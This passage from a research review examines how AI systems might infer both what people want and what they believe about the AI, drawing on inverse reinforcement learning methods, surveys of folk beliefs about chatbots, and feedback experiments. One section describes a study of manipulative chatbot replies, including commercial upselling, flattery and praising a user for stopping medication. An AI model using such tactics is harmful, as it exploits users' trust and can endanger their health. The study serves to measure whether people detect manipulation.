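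Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this detour in their own words and 31 others to explain a different path. In both cases, the three most likely types of explanation, out of four, were the same for the people and the model. In another test, the diner went to a donut shop on two days out of three, yet the model assigned a 59% probability that he preferred the vegetarian cafe, with temptation explaining the donut shop visits. Of 50 people, 54% thought he preferred the cafe. The paper's margin of error is 7 percentage points, so people may really have been evenly split.

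The diner was fictional, so there were no real tastes to show who was right, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority. Human judgement is still a defensible standard, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs assumptions from somewhere. It works less well for beliefs about AI, because if most people share a misconception about chatbots, human judges will not recognise it when they explain a user's behaviour.

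### Fitting rewards and beliefs to the same demonstrations

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, replaced the exhaustive search with a method that can handle larger problems. They distinguish the demonstrator's reward function R, her beliefs P_A about what actions lead to, and the real probabilities P. The probability of a recorded trajectory, given its starting point, is then

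$$\prod_t \;\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\,R,P_A)\;\times\;P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The first factor describes why she chose each action, and the second describes what happened next. The algorithm starts from a rough guess and repeatedly adjusts all the estimates to make the recorded trajectories more probable.

They tested it on a simulated traveller crossing a satellite image, where moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Their algorithm needed fewer demonstrations than two methods that did not revise their estimate of the terrain, and its results carried over better to a second image. Although the formula allows for mistaken beliefs, they assumed in this test that the traveller's beliefs were correct. That makes the problem far easier, because every recorded move then also shows what she believed would happen. If her beliefs may be false, the second factor contains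 no information about them, and the algorithm has to infer both R and P_A from her choices alone.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a problem with inferring beliefs and preferences together without further constraints. To explain why someone chose an action, the algorithm raises its estimates of both the reward they get from it and their optimism about where it leads, but it cannot tell how much each contributed to the choice. The paper therefore argues for a prior, an assumption about which beliefs are likely before any data come in.

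A person's beliefs can also change during a task as they see more. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) infers these changing beliefs together with the reward and the person's assumptions about the task. It recovered the assumptions and rewards of simulated agents that misunderstood their environment while foraging for food.

### GeReL: learning from ratings of a robot

In most of these methods, the false beliefs are about the world or a set of controls. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow for false beliefs about a robot, but they give their algorithm those beliefs in advance. Gong and Zhang infer both the beliefs and what the person wants. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner stays out of the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty. An algorithm that assumes she knows could infer that she wants the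 robot to go in and get stuck.

Their method, GeReL, starts with a model of how people rate. A person imagines what a sensible robot would do, given what she wants and what she thinks the robot's actions lead to. This gives a probability π(a|s) for each action in each situation. If the robot then takes actions a₁ to aₙ, her expected rating is

$$\hat\gamma=\gamma_{\max}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

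where γ_max is the highest possible rating. The real rating may differ from this by some random noise. Suppose the top rating is 5 and a run has three steps. If she gave each action a probability of 0.9, the expected rating is 4.5. If the last action had a probability of only 0.1, it falls to about 2.2.

In this model, people judge actions by what they think those actions should achieve. The bootstrapped-return method of Marklund and Van Roy does not protect against false beliefs in that case, so the learner has to estimate the beliefs too. GeReL estimates both the weights that the person puts on a list of known features, such as whether the robot is wet, and the probability she gives to each possible result of each action in each situation. On a grid with 49 squares and four moves, her beliefs consist of 196 lists of probabilities.

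It would take too long to calculate exactly how likely every combination is, so Gong and Zhang use *variational inference*. They choose a simple family of probability distributions with adjustable settings and look for the member closest to the exact answer. The weights follow a bell curve, and each list of beliefs follows a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard way to express uncertainty about a list of probabilities. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

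1. Draw a sample of possible weights and beliefs from the current distributions.
2. For each, work out what behaviour such a person would expect from the robot.
3. Predict the ratings she would give and compare them with the real ones.
4. Shift the distributions towards the samples that predicted well, without straying too far from the prior.

To keep this manageable, GeReL treats the weights and the beliefs as independent of each other, but the data often link them. For example, the prices that Nora and Ines will pay fit either a high value and a low chance of success, or the reverse. Independent distributions cannot represent this link, so the method will tend to settle on one explanation and understate the uncertainty about it.

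### GeReL in simulation

Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL on a seven-by-seven grid with a good corner and a bad corner. One simulated person thought that the robot's up and down commands were swapped, and another had all four directions wrong. The table gives the distance between each method's estimates and the truth, where lower is better:

| Method | How it treats beliefs | Rewards, up/down swapped | Beliefs, up/down swapped | Rewards, all directions wrong | Beliefs, all directions wrong |
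|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | estimates them | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Herman and colleagues' method, adapted to ratings | estimates them | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with beliefs fixed | assumes they are correct | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | assumes they are correct | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

When up and down were swapped, the two methods that assumed correct beliefs moved towards the opposite of the true rewards. This happened because someone who wants the robot at the top but thinks the commands are swapped approves of "down" almost everywhere, as does someone who wants it at the bottom and knows how the commands work.

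The two people differ mainly in how strongly they feel about each move, because the choice of direction matters more near where they want the robot to be. A learner can use this difference only if it has the right formula for how the strength of a preference affects a rating. Here the formula was right by design, because the simulated people used it to produce their ratings. Even with this advantage, GeReL's error in the rewards was about half that of the methods that ignored false beliefs. The experiment shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but real people may not rate moves according to this formula.

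### The coffee robot

The user study is more interesting because real people held false beliefs about a robot. The robot had to fetch a cup of coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella would keep it dry but might make it spill the coffee. One group of participants saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a wheeled one, and both groups watched the same seven runs. The researchers had decided that the humanoid was less likely to spill the coffee than the wheeled robot. As the survey answers in the previous section showed, participants believed the opposite, and they also cared more about the humanoid getting wet.

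GeReL inferred both differences from the ratings. The version that assumed correct beliefs concluded that people cared more about the *wheeled* robot getting wet, probably because it underestimated how much they minded the humanoid getting wet. People rated the humanoid poorly when it went out in the rain without an umbrella. If they had known that it rarely spills, a slight dislike of wet robots would explain those ratings, since the umbrella would have had almost no downside. But they thought it would probably spill, so they must have minded it getting wet a good deal.

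Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly testing joint inference on beliefs about an AI, but its evidence is thin. Gong and Zhang recruited 20 people online per group and kept only 12 per group after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. The ground truth is two answers on a five-point scale, and the differences between the groups were only just significant (p = 0.047 for the belief and 0.027 for the preference). Participants gave these answers before seeing the robot act, so their beliefs may have changed by the time they rated it.

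The main check was whether the two groups came out in the right order on both questions. Guessing would get both orders right about one time in four. Seven ratings are also very few for estimating both a person's beliefs and her wishes, so the prior probably had a large influence on the estimates. The researchers also told the learner in advance which features mattered, and they could not do that for a chatbot.

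The failure of the version that ignored false beliefs is probably the more reliable result, because it agrees with the simulations and follows from how people rated the umbrella. GeReL has not yet been shown to correct such errors for individual people.

### Beliefs that change as people watch

Gong and Zhang kept the number of runs small partly so that participants wouldn't learn too much about the robot. Lee, Fong and colleagues modeled this learning in *Getting to Know One Another* (2020). Their robot helps a person collect items on a shopping list that only she knows. It tracks what might be on the list, what she can pick up, and what she thinks the *robot* can pick up.

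For the last of these, the robot counts the successes and failures she has seen and assumes she updates her opinion based on them. If she started with no opinion and saw three successes and one failure, the robot would assume she now expects it to succeed about 75% of the time. It also earns a bonus for bringing her beliefs closer to the truth, so it sometimes demonstrates what it can't do, such as by hovering above the sweets it can't grasp.

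The researchers tested this with a real robot and 28 people, four of whom they excluded. Over the last three of five rounds, teams with the new robot scored significantly higher than teams with a standard one. Participants' beliefs about what the new robot could do became more accurate, and they reported more trust in it. But the standard robot lacked the model of the person's abilities, the model of her beliefs and the bonus. The study therefore can't show whether inferring her beliefs helped, or whether knowing her abilities would have been enough.

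*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses a simpler model that represents how much the person trusts the robot with a single number. That number is easier to infer than a full set of beliefs, but it can't represent someone who trusts a robot with plastic bottles and not with wine glasses. People's beliefs about chatbots are likely to vary by task in the same way.

Lee and colleagues' approach could suit chatbots, since an assistant has a record of what it has done in front of the user. That record would not include what she has picked up from the news, friends or other products, so the system would need another way to estimate her opinion of the assistant at the start of the conversation, such as asking her or surveying similar users.

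### Language models and dialogue

These methods all require someone to list the possible situations, goals and beliefs by hand. Language models may supply them from ordinary text. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), a language model only translates English sentences about what someone believes into logical formulas. A separate program calculates which combinations of goals and beliefs would explain the person's actions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) similarly infers a goal from people's actions and requests.

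By 2026, language models were doing more of the inference themselves. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a model predict what a human partner would do under each possible goal, then judge how well each prediction fits what she did. *UserHarness* (2026) gives a model explicit rules for tracking what the characters in a story believe, such as that someone who did not see a change keeps her old belief and acts on it. Of the two, only *UserHarness* tracks false beliefs, and only those of fictional characters in stories that mention who saw what.

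Two recent tests are closer to everyday use. *BASIS* uses requests that rest on a false belief, and compares a model's direct answers with those it gives when it must first infer what the user believes and use that in its answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) gives an agent instructions from a user who has an incomplete or mistaken idea of what her project requires. The agent does best if it meets the real requirements before she has worked them out. In both tests, users are mistaken about the software or the task, not the AI.

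*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) uses 100 planning problems in which a person and a robot have different models of the task, and asks language models to identify the person's true goals from her plan. In one experiment, the models could ask questions first. Mistral asked six on average, Qwen four and Gemma two. Another language model, DeepSeek, answered as the person after receiving her true goals, which makes the problem easier than it would be with a real user, who may describe her goal in terms of what she thinks the robot can do.

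The agent in *Don't Box Me In* (2026) infers a belief about the AI from dialogue. Its instructions tell a language model to write down the user's unstated wishes, with a confidence score for each, and what the user believes the AI currently knows about them. This could be useful because someone who thinks a chatbot remembers last week's conversation will leave out things she assumes it already knows. But the instructions cover only the user's beliefs about what the AI knows about them, not beliefs about its abilities or goals.

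No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to infer both people's wishes and their beliefs about an AI's abilities or intentions, and then check both inferences against real users. This gap matters because people's ratings of an AI's suggestions can depend on what they believe about the AI as well as on what they want. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), for example, infers people's motivations from their behaviour and has participants rate actions that an AI agent might take for them. One participant thought the suggested actions would help her but doubted that the agent could carry them out, and the paper acknowledges that such expectations may have limited the ratings.

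Conversation logs alone may not contain enough information to infer users' beliefs and preferences more accurately. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real chats in which users asked for things the chatbot could not do. Some users revealed their thinking, for example by insisting that the chatbot could do what it had just declined to do. But when a user stops writing, she may have got what she wanted or given up.

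Researchers can create the false beliefs they want to study. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, did so with teams of three people searching a collapsed building in Minecraft. The players left numbered markers to tell each other which rooms contained victims, but one player in each team had secretly received a key with two of the numbers swapped. A program used the markers that players placed and the victims they had seen to work out who had the wrong key. It was right significantly more often than chance, and about as often as human observers.

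The same design would work for an assistant. Researchers could tell half the participants that it can open web links and the other half that it can't, and pay everyone according to a fixed list of results. The researchers would then know what participants believed and what they wanted. A method like GeReL would have to recover both from the ratings, without relying on two questionnaire answers.

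## Surveys and interviews: what people believe about chatbots

A method like GeReL needs a prior over people's beliefs, and surveys could supply one for beliefs about chatbots. If most users think a chatbot looks up its answers, a learner should assume a new user thinks so too until her behaviour suggests otherwise.

Large surveys mostly ask how people feel about AI, not how they think it works. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center and found that 49% used chatbots. The questions covered use, worries and confidence in companies, but not how a chatbot arrives at an answer or whether it has a mind. The closest question was what type of AI first came to mind, and 29% of respondents named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 3% search engines and fewer than 0.5% AI agents. These answers are weak evidence of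 what people think an AI can do.

Folk models are people's everyday explanations of how a chatbot works and what it is trying to do. Most of the evidence on them comes from interviews with a few dozen people at a time, many of them students. Researchers can learn from these interviews which beliefs exist and how people reason from them, but they can't estimate from 20 students what share of all users holds a belief.

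### How a chatbot produces its answers

When the Searchlight Institute surveyed Americans about what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question, 45% thought that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses. In both accounts, the answer exists before anyone asks the question, but a language model composes its answer as it goes. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, and the software picks one.

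The folk model most common in interviews is closer to the truth. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser. The students looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient, planned a trip to a city, and explained why they thought Copilot had answered as it did. They most commonly thought of it as a search engine that summarises the results it finds. This is roughly right, since Copilot runs a Bing search and gives the results to a language model.

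The participants stopped agreeing when the interviewers asked how Copilot chooses what to include. Nearly all of them said "popularity", but some meant the top search results, while others meant the pages with the most clicks, the claims that most sources repeat, or the answers that earlier users had liked.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) similarly found that women who used chatbots for sexual and reproductive health questions often assumed the system rephrased online sources or searched databases. This is roughly true of a chatbot with a search tool, but a chatbot without one relies on patterns it learned in training. Someone who thinks every answer comes from a web page may blame a bad source for a claim the model made up.

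These beliefs also shape what people type. Some of Seymour and colleagues' participants wrote long prompts because they thought a more detailed question would get a more detailed answer. Others split a task into short prompts because they thought Copilot missed things in long ones. A learner that treats instructions as evidence of what someone wants could easily go wrong, because a short prompt may mean that the user has few requirements or that she is saving the rest for later. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, participants often blamed their own wording, and a user who does that may not give a bad answer a low rating.

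Participants also thought that rewording a question would change the answer, but that repeating it word for word would not, as long as the sources stayed the same. But many chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer even from the same sources.

Few people seem to wonder unprompted how a chatbot produces its answers. None of the 20 students asked Copilot how it had produced an answer. An interviewer who asks whether a chatbot can explain itself may therefore be recording an opinion that the participant formed on the spot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked people separately whether they saw ChatGPT's responses as explanations and whether they thought the responses described how it had arrived at its answer. These questions differ because a chatbot can give good reasons for a claim about thyme even if those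 reasons played no part in producing the claim.

In a study by Seymour and colleagues, a participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, and one of its citations led to a course on talking to people in distress, which has "Sage & Thyme" in its name. The participant first took the link as a sign of reliability and noticed the mistake only after the interviewer asked what the site was about. The presence of citations reassured most participants enough that they did not open them.

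### What it remembers and who else learns of it

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three places where a chatbot can hold information. The first is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which are set in training and do not change during a conversation. The second is the current conversation, as long as it fits into the text the model can process at once. The third is separate storage, where the product may keep notes, profiles or old chats and insert parts of them into later prompts. So whether a chatbot "remembers me" depends on which of these a person means and how the company has set up the product.

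Users are often unsure about chatbots' memory. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant said "I don't know how it works", another was not sure that a memory function existed, and a third thought it was a way to upload documents. Even a participant who was an AI researcher had never used the function.

Participants in Seymour and colleagues' study complained that Copilot, unlike TikTok, did not know them well enough to make good recommendations, so they had to put everything into the prompt. Many did not count TikTok's recommendation system as AI. They called it "the algorithm" and expected it to learn from what they did without being told.

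One participant believed that Copilot teaches itself from other people's reactions to its answers. This is roughly true when companies train later models on users' ratings, and believing it could lead someone to rate answers strategically.

People also have to guess where their information goes. Some of the women in the health study thought that companies collected only their conversations, or only their own side of them, and no personal or technical data. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), participants used chatbots that connect to travel services. Everyone who tested ChatGPT thought it passed the user's details to Expedia and returned a link. A user who believes this might leave out her budget or health needs because she expects a travel company to see them. A system that infers her values from the request alone would then infer that she has no budget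 limit or health needs.

### Intentions, feelings and consciousness

Colombatto and Fleming, in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), asked 300 US residents to rate how capable ChatGPT is of having subjective experience, on a scale from 1 ("clearly not an experiencer") to 100. Two thirds chose a number above 1. An answer of 5 counts towards that share as much as an answer of 95, so the result shows that most respondents did not rule out experience, but it does not show that most think ChatGPT has it.

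Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) later found similar results in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They asked 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to rate how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups. Cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75, and physiological ones, such as feeling tired, 1.12. The "emotional" group included having intentions, holding beliefs and being self-aware, which suggests that people mostly deny that language models intend anything when researchers ask them directly.

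People can sound different when they discuss a particular answer than when they are asked about chatbots in general. One of Seymour and colleagues' participants thought that Copilot was not allowed to give its opinion about a news event, so it "sneaks in an article" that reflects it. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Rapp and colleagues of how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Those with a computer science background or a lot of experience saw an error, while novices tended to see the model acting of its own accord and found it uncanny. A general question about intentions might miss such beliefs, because they seem to form when something odd happens.

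Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether the way people hear about language models affects these beliefs. In November 2024, they randomly assigned each participant to one of three videos or to no video, with about 117 people in each group. The videos lasted less than five minutes and shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how models learn from data. One section differed. It presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, as tools and explained what they are good for, or as companions with intentions of their own. Only the companion video changed what people thought about the models' minds:

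| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like the models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The cognitive and emotional ratings both rose by about half a point. The average emotional rating was still close to the bottom of the scale, so the video weakened people's denial that chatbots have feelings but did not convince them that chatbots do. The averages also don't show whether everyone's ratings changed a little or a few people's changed a lot.

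Participants may have repeated what they had just heard, or guessed what the researchers were looking for. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, which is evidence against the first explanation.

The other videos changed different beliefs. People who saw the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who saw the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31). Those who saw the tool or machine video were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15) than people who saw no video (4.70). Watching any video made people surer of their answers about mental capacities, even the machine and tool videos, which did not change those answers. This is a problem for a learner, because people's confidence in a belief about AI may reflect only that they recently heard something about the subject.

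Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had a similar effect. Across all groups, cognitive ratings fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while emotional ratings barely changed (2.14 and 2.19). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But they screened the first sample by how much people said they knew about AI and the second by how often people used language models, so the samples may have differed from the start. Some people in the second sample had also just done a task using deliberately unreliable answers from a fictitious chatbot. Among people who saw the companion or tool video, doing this task first was associated with lower cognitive ratings.

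### Whose interests it serves

Distrust of AI companies is widespread. In the Pew survey, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. The survey also found that 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected the opposite. The questions were about companies and AI in general, so the answers don't show whether a user thinks a chatbot is recommending a laptop because it suits her or because someone paid for the recommendation.

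Several of Seymour and colleagues' participants thought that companies might pay to appear in Copilot's answers, as they do in search results. They usually suspected this when a result looked odd and they could not otherwise explain it. Many also assumed that Copilot favours Microsoft's own sites, but this bothered them much less, and one called it "just basic business".

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, tested whether people notice when a chatbot is manipulative. They showed 34 regular users, all under 30, eleven pairs of chatbot replies. One reply in each pair used a manipulative tactic and the other answered the same request without it. In one pair, a user asks which colour of light helps with sleep, and the manipulative reply adds a list of night lights to buy. In another, a user has stopped taking medication, and the manipulative reply congratulates them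 on their spiritual journey. The interviewers first asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, and defined the tactic only for participants who said no.

Participants easily noticed commercial bias, intrusive personal questions and a chatbot posing as an expert. They more often missed flattery, politeness and unnecessary length, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. Some noticed one of these tactics but preferred the reply anyway because they found it comforting or convenient. Some participants blamed the company, while others blamed the model or the user.

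The study probably makes people look more alert than they are, because it gave them a clean version of the answer for comparison and asked them about manipulation. People don't get that help outside an interview. Even with it, these users were better at spotting a chatbot that behaves like a salesman than one that flatters them. A learner that modelled suspicion as a single number, like the trust model in the previous section, would not capture this difference.

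### What makes a belief about a chatbot mistaken

It is tempting to mark people's answers against a list of facts about language models. Lin shows why this can go wrong. He calls a claim a misconception if it blurs an important distinction and leads to a false conclusion about the system in question. One such distinction is between the model as training leaves it and the finished product, which may add search, tools and memory. This makes whether a belief is mistaken depend on the product:

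| Belief | Roughly true if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| It looks things up. | the product searches the web before it answers | the model answers from its weights alone |
| It remembers my last chat. | the product saves chats or notes and inserts them into new prompts | each conversation starts from nothing |
| It learns from what I tell it. | the company later trains a model on the conversation | nobody uses the conversation for training |
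| It can read my files. | it runs as an agent with access to them | it sees only what the user pastes in |

Many beliefs that were false of early chatbots are true of current ones, and the same person may use both kinds of product in one day. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* gives the example of someone who uses an employer's chatbot that can access internal documents but not the internet, and also an agent that can open files on the user's own computer. A learner therefore needs to check a user's beliefs against the product she was using at the time. The Searchlight answers are hard to mark right or wrong for the same reason. Someone who says that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer is right that it may search but wrong that it finds the answer ready-made.

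Experts can be mistaken by this standard too. Lin's list includes the view that a language model is "just autocomplete". That description is correct for the original training task, but someone who relies on it will underestimate what a model can do once it can use tools and react to the results.

People's beliefs about whether chatbots have intentions or consciousness can't be marked right or wrong, because there is no agreed answer. Lin holds that language models have no unified beliefs or intentions and are not conscious. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character a user talks to may well have beliefs, desires and intentions. They are responding to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls the lasting companion an illusion. He points out that each reply is a separate computation, and that a different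 data centre may handle each one, so nothing with a continuous mind is present throughout the chat.

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch about where the character exists. They think it exists in the conversation, where the user and the model sustain it together, much as players sustain the characters in a role-playing game. Under a test they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, something has mental states if attributing them to it makes its behaviour much easier to predict accurately. A chatbot character may pass this test, whereas a volleyball with a painted face fails because believing that it is lonely does not help anyone predict what it will do. Keeling and Street defend their view only as plausible, assume Dennett's test without arguing for it, and take no position on whether such characters are conscious.

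A learner can often avoid the dispute over whether chatbots can want or feel anything. Suppose a user says that her chatbot wants to keep her talking. Her choices depend on what she expects it to do, such as end every answer with another question, and the learner can check that expectation against the chatbot's logs. The learner can't avoid the dispute when what she wants depends on the belief itself. If she spares the chatbot tedious work because she thinks it might suffer, nobody can say what she would prefer if she knew whether it could.

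### What people say and what they do

Seymour and colleagues' participants said they would check anything important, but didn't open the citations. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap between what people said and what they did among 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models. The students said the models were bad for their writing, thinking and skills, but kept using them because they feared falling behind colleagues who used them. They also alternated between treating the model as a tool and as a person, depending on the problem they were dealing with. A student who does this might truthfully answer the same survey question differently on different days.

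Viana and colleagues conclude that continued use is not evidence of satisfaction, which is a problem for any learner that counts return visits as approval. Ammari and colleagues' analysis of 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates provides an example. An apology from ChatGPT was the best predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of every kind of completed task. Ammari and colleagues think that students find it rewarding when the system admits a failure and repairs it. It could also be that only committed users argue with a chatbot long enough to get an apology. On either explanation, such a learner might infer that students want ChatGPT to apologise.

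The same difficulty arises when researchers use these studies to draw conclusions about feedback. Suppose that people who suspect a chatbot of serving advertisers also give it lower ratings. Their suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or worse answers may have made them both suspicious and dissatisfied. Researchers can't tell which from an interview or a one-off survey. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to videos, but changing a belief does not necessarily change behaviour. In their second experiment, the videos had little overall effect on how often people adopted a chatbot's answers. To find out whether beliefs change ratings, researchers have to alter what people believe and then have them judge the same answers.

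## Controlled experiments: how beliefs about the AI change feedback

Alongside their theory, Dandekar and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether beliefs about an AI change people's feedback. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws and safely overtake a slower car. The second watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips drawn at random from the same set.

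All the clips showed legal driving without accidents. In each pair, the car drove the same route for the same amount of time, but in one clip it saved time in a way that left less room for error, such as overtaking a slow car instead of waiting behind it. A labeller who judges only what happens in the clips has no reason to answer differently after seeing a crash. If she judges by what she thinks the car will do, as the belief-based preference model assumes, the crash should make her favour the clip with the more cautious driving.

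People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash favours more cautious driving about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the study can't show whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe video made them less cautious, or both.

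### Who and what the driving study left out

The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 138, or 46 per group. They kept only people who strongly preferred normal driving to hitting a guardrail or running a red light, and who were extremely confident in that preference. This left 146 people, eight of whom they removed at random to make the groups equal. The result therefore applies to attentive people with firm views about bad driving. Because the exclusions came after the videos, they may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

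The analysis then used only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Dandekar and colleagues reasonably explain that low confidence on such platforms often comes from rushing, but the videos may also have affected confidence. Suppose someone prefers the cautious clip in eight of the 15 pairs, whichever video she sees. If seeing the crash makes her extremely confident about those eight and unsure about the rest, the analysis will count her as always cautious, even though her choices haven't changed. Repeating the analysis on all the answers would show how much this affects the results.

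It is also unclear whether the videos worked by changing beliefs about the car. After the video, participants wrote which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated each answer for safety from 1 to 10. Answers from people who had seen the crash got lower ratings, but the paper doesn't report whether the difference was statistically significant. Someone who has just watched a car crash will also tend to mention crashing when asked what the car should learn, whether or not she expects another crash.

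The crash may simply have made people think about danger, which could make them prefer caution in any car. It may also have changed how much they care about safety, much as the robot's appearance in Gong and Zhang's study affected both what people believed and what they wanted. A learner should discount the labellers' extra caution if the crash gave them a false belief about the car, but keep it if the crash reminded them of a risk they do care about.

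### People who know they are training an AI

Beliefs about how an AI learns can change behaviour as well. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Their 213 participants each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half of the participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would encounter in a later session.

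Participants who thought they were training an AI refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the others (p = 0.01), but accepted offers of $4 to $6 about as often. In a second experiment, people also refused more unfair offers when they believed that only others would meet the AI, so they were not just trying to get better offers for themselves later.

Refusing cost very little, though. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $2 cost ten cents if that round was chosen, or less than half a cent on average. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam on every round to remind them that an AI was learning from them. The picture may have made them feel watched, which may have made them want to look principled.

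*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same change in behaviour across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis. The researchers also invited participants back and told them that their responses would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before still refused unfair offers more often, which the researchers attribute to habit.

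A learner that treated these refusals as ordinary choices would overestimate how much money people give up to avoid an unfair split when nobody is learning from them. But the refusals are good evidence of how people want the AI to behave, which for many purposes is what a developer needs to know. The developer has to decide which of the two the learner should infer. To find out how people choose when they are not teaching, the developer should observe them before they start teaching, because the habit makes their later choices a poor baseline.

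Participants did not know how the AI would use their responses, so they had to guess what a refusal would teach it. Their guess was sensible for an AI that proposes splits with the goal of getting them accepted. The experiments therefore show that people change their behaviour based on what they believe about the AI, but don't test what happens when that belief is false.

### Rewards as messages

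How people give rewards and punishments also depends on how they expect the learner to interpret them. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had people train a virtual animal and compared two possible expectations. A teacher may expect the animal to seek as much reward as possible, or to treat each reward or punishment as a comment on what it has just done.

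For example, a person might teach a robot dog to walk to a door three steps away by giving it 1 point for every step towards the door and taking away half a point for every step back. If the dog treats the points as comments on its steps, it walks to the door. If it tries to collect as many points as possible, it steps forwards and backwards forever, because each round trip earns half a point, while walking straight to the door earns only three points in total.

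The comment model fitted the feedback better in both of Ho and colleagues' experiments, one with isolated actions and one in which the animal learned over time. A later paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, states the conclusion in its title. People who teach this way may be right about what they want and what the animal did, but their feedback misleads a reward-seeking learner because they expect it to learn differently.

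RLHF avoids part of this problem by treating feedback as evidence about a reward function, but misinterpreting the feedback can still have similar results.

### Should a learner expect to be taught?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person *literal* if she just acts on her wishes, and *pedagogic* if she chooses actions that will inform the learner. A learner can assume either when it interprets her behaviour. In Treiman and colleagues' experiments, a learner that assumed people were pedagogic would allow for the possibility that some participants refused an unfair offer in order to teach it.

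Expecting to be taught can make a robot much more useful. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, consider a robot helping someone to cook. The robot does not know which recipe θ she has in mind, so it gives each one a probability b(θ). The person chooses her action a according to

$$\pi(a\mid\theta,b)\;\propto\;e^{\beta Q(a,b;\theta)},\qquad b'(\theta)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid\theta,b)\,b(\theta).$$

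Q is how well she expects the two of them to do if she takes action a. It depends on b, because an action that corrects the robot's belief gets her better help later. The second formula is the robot's update, which raises the probability of each recipe that would have made her action likely, taking into account that she knows the robot is uncertain.

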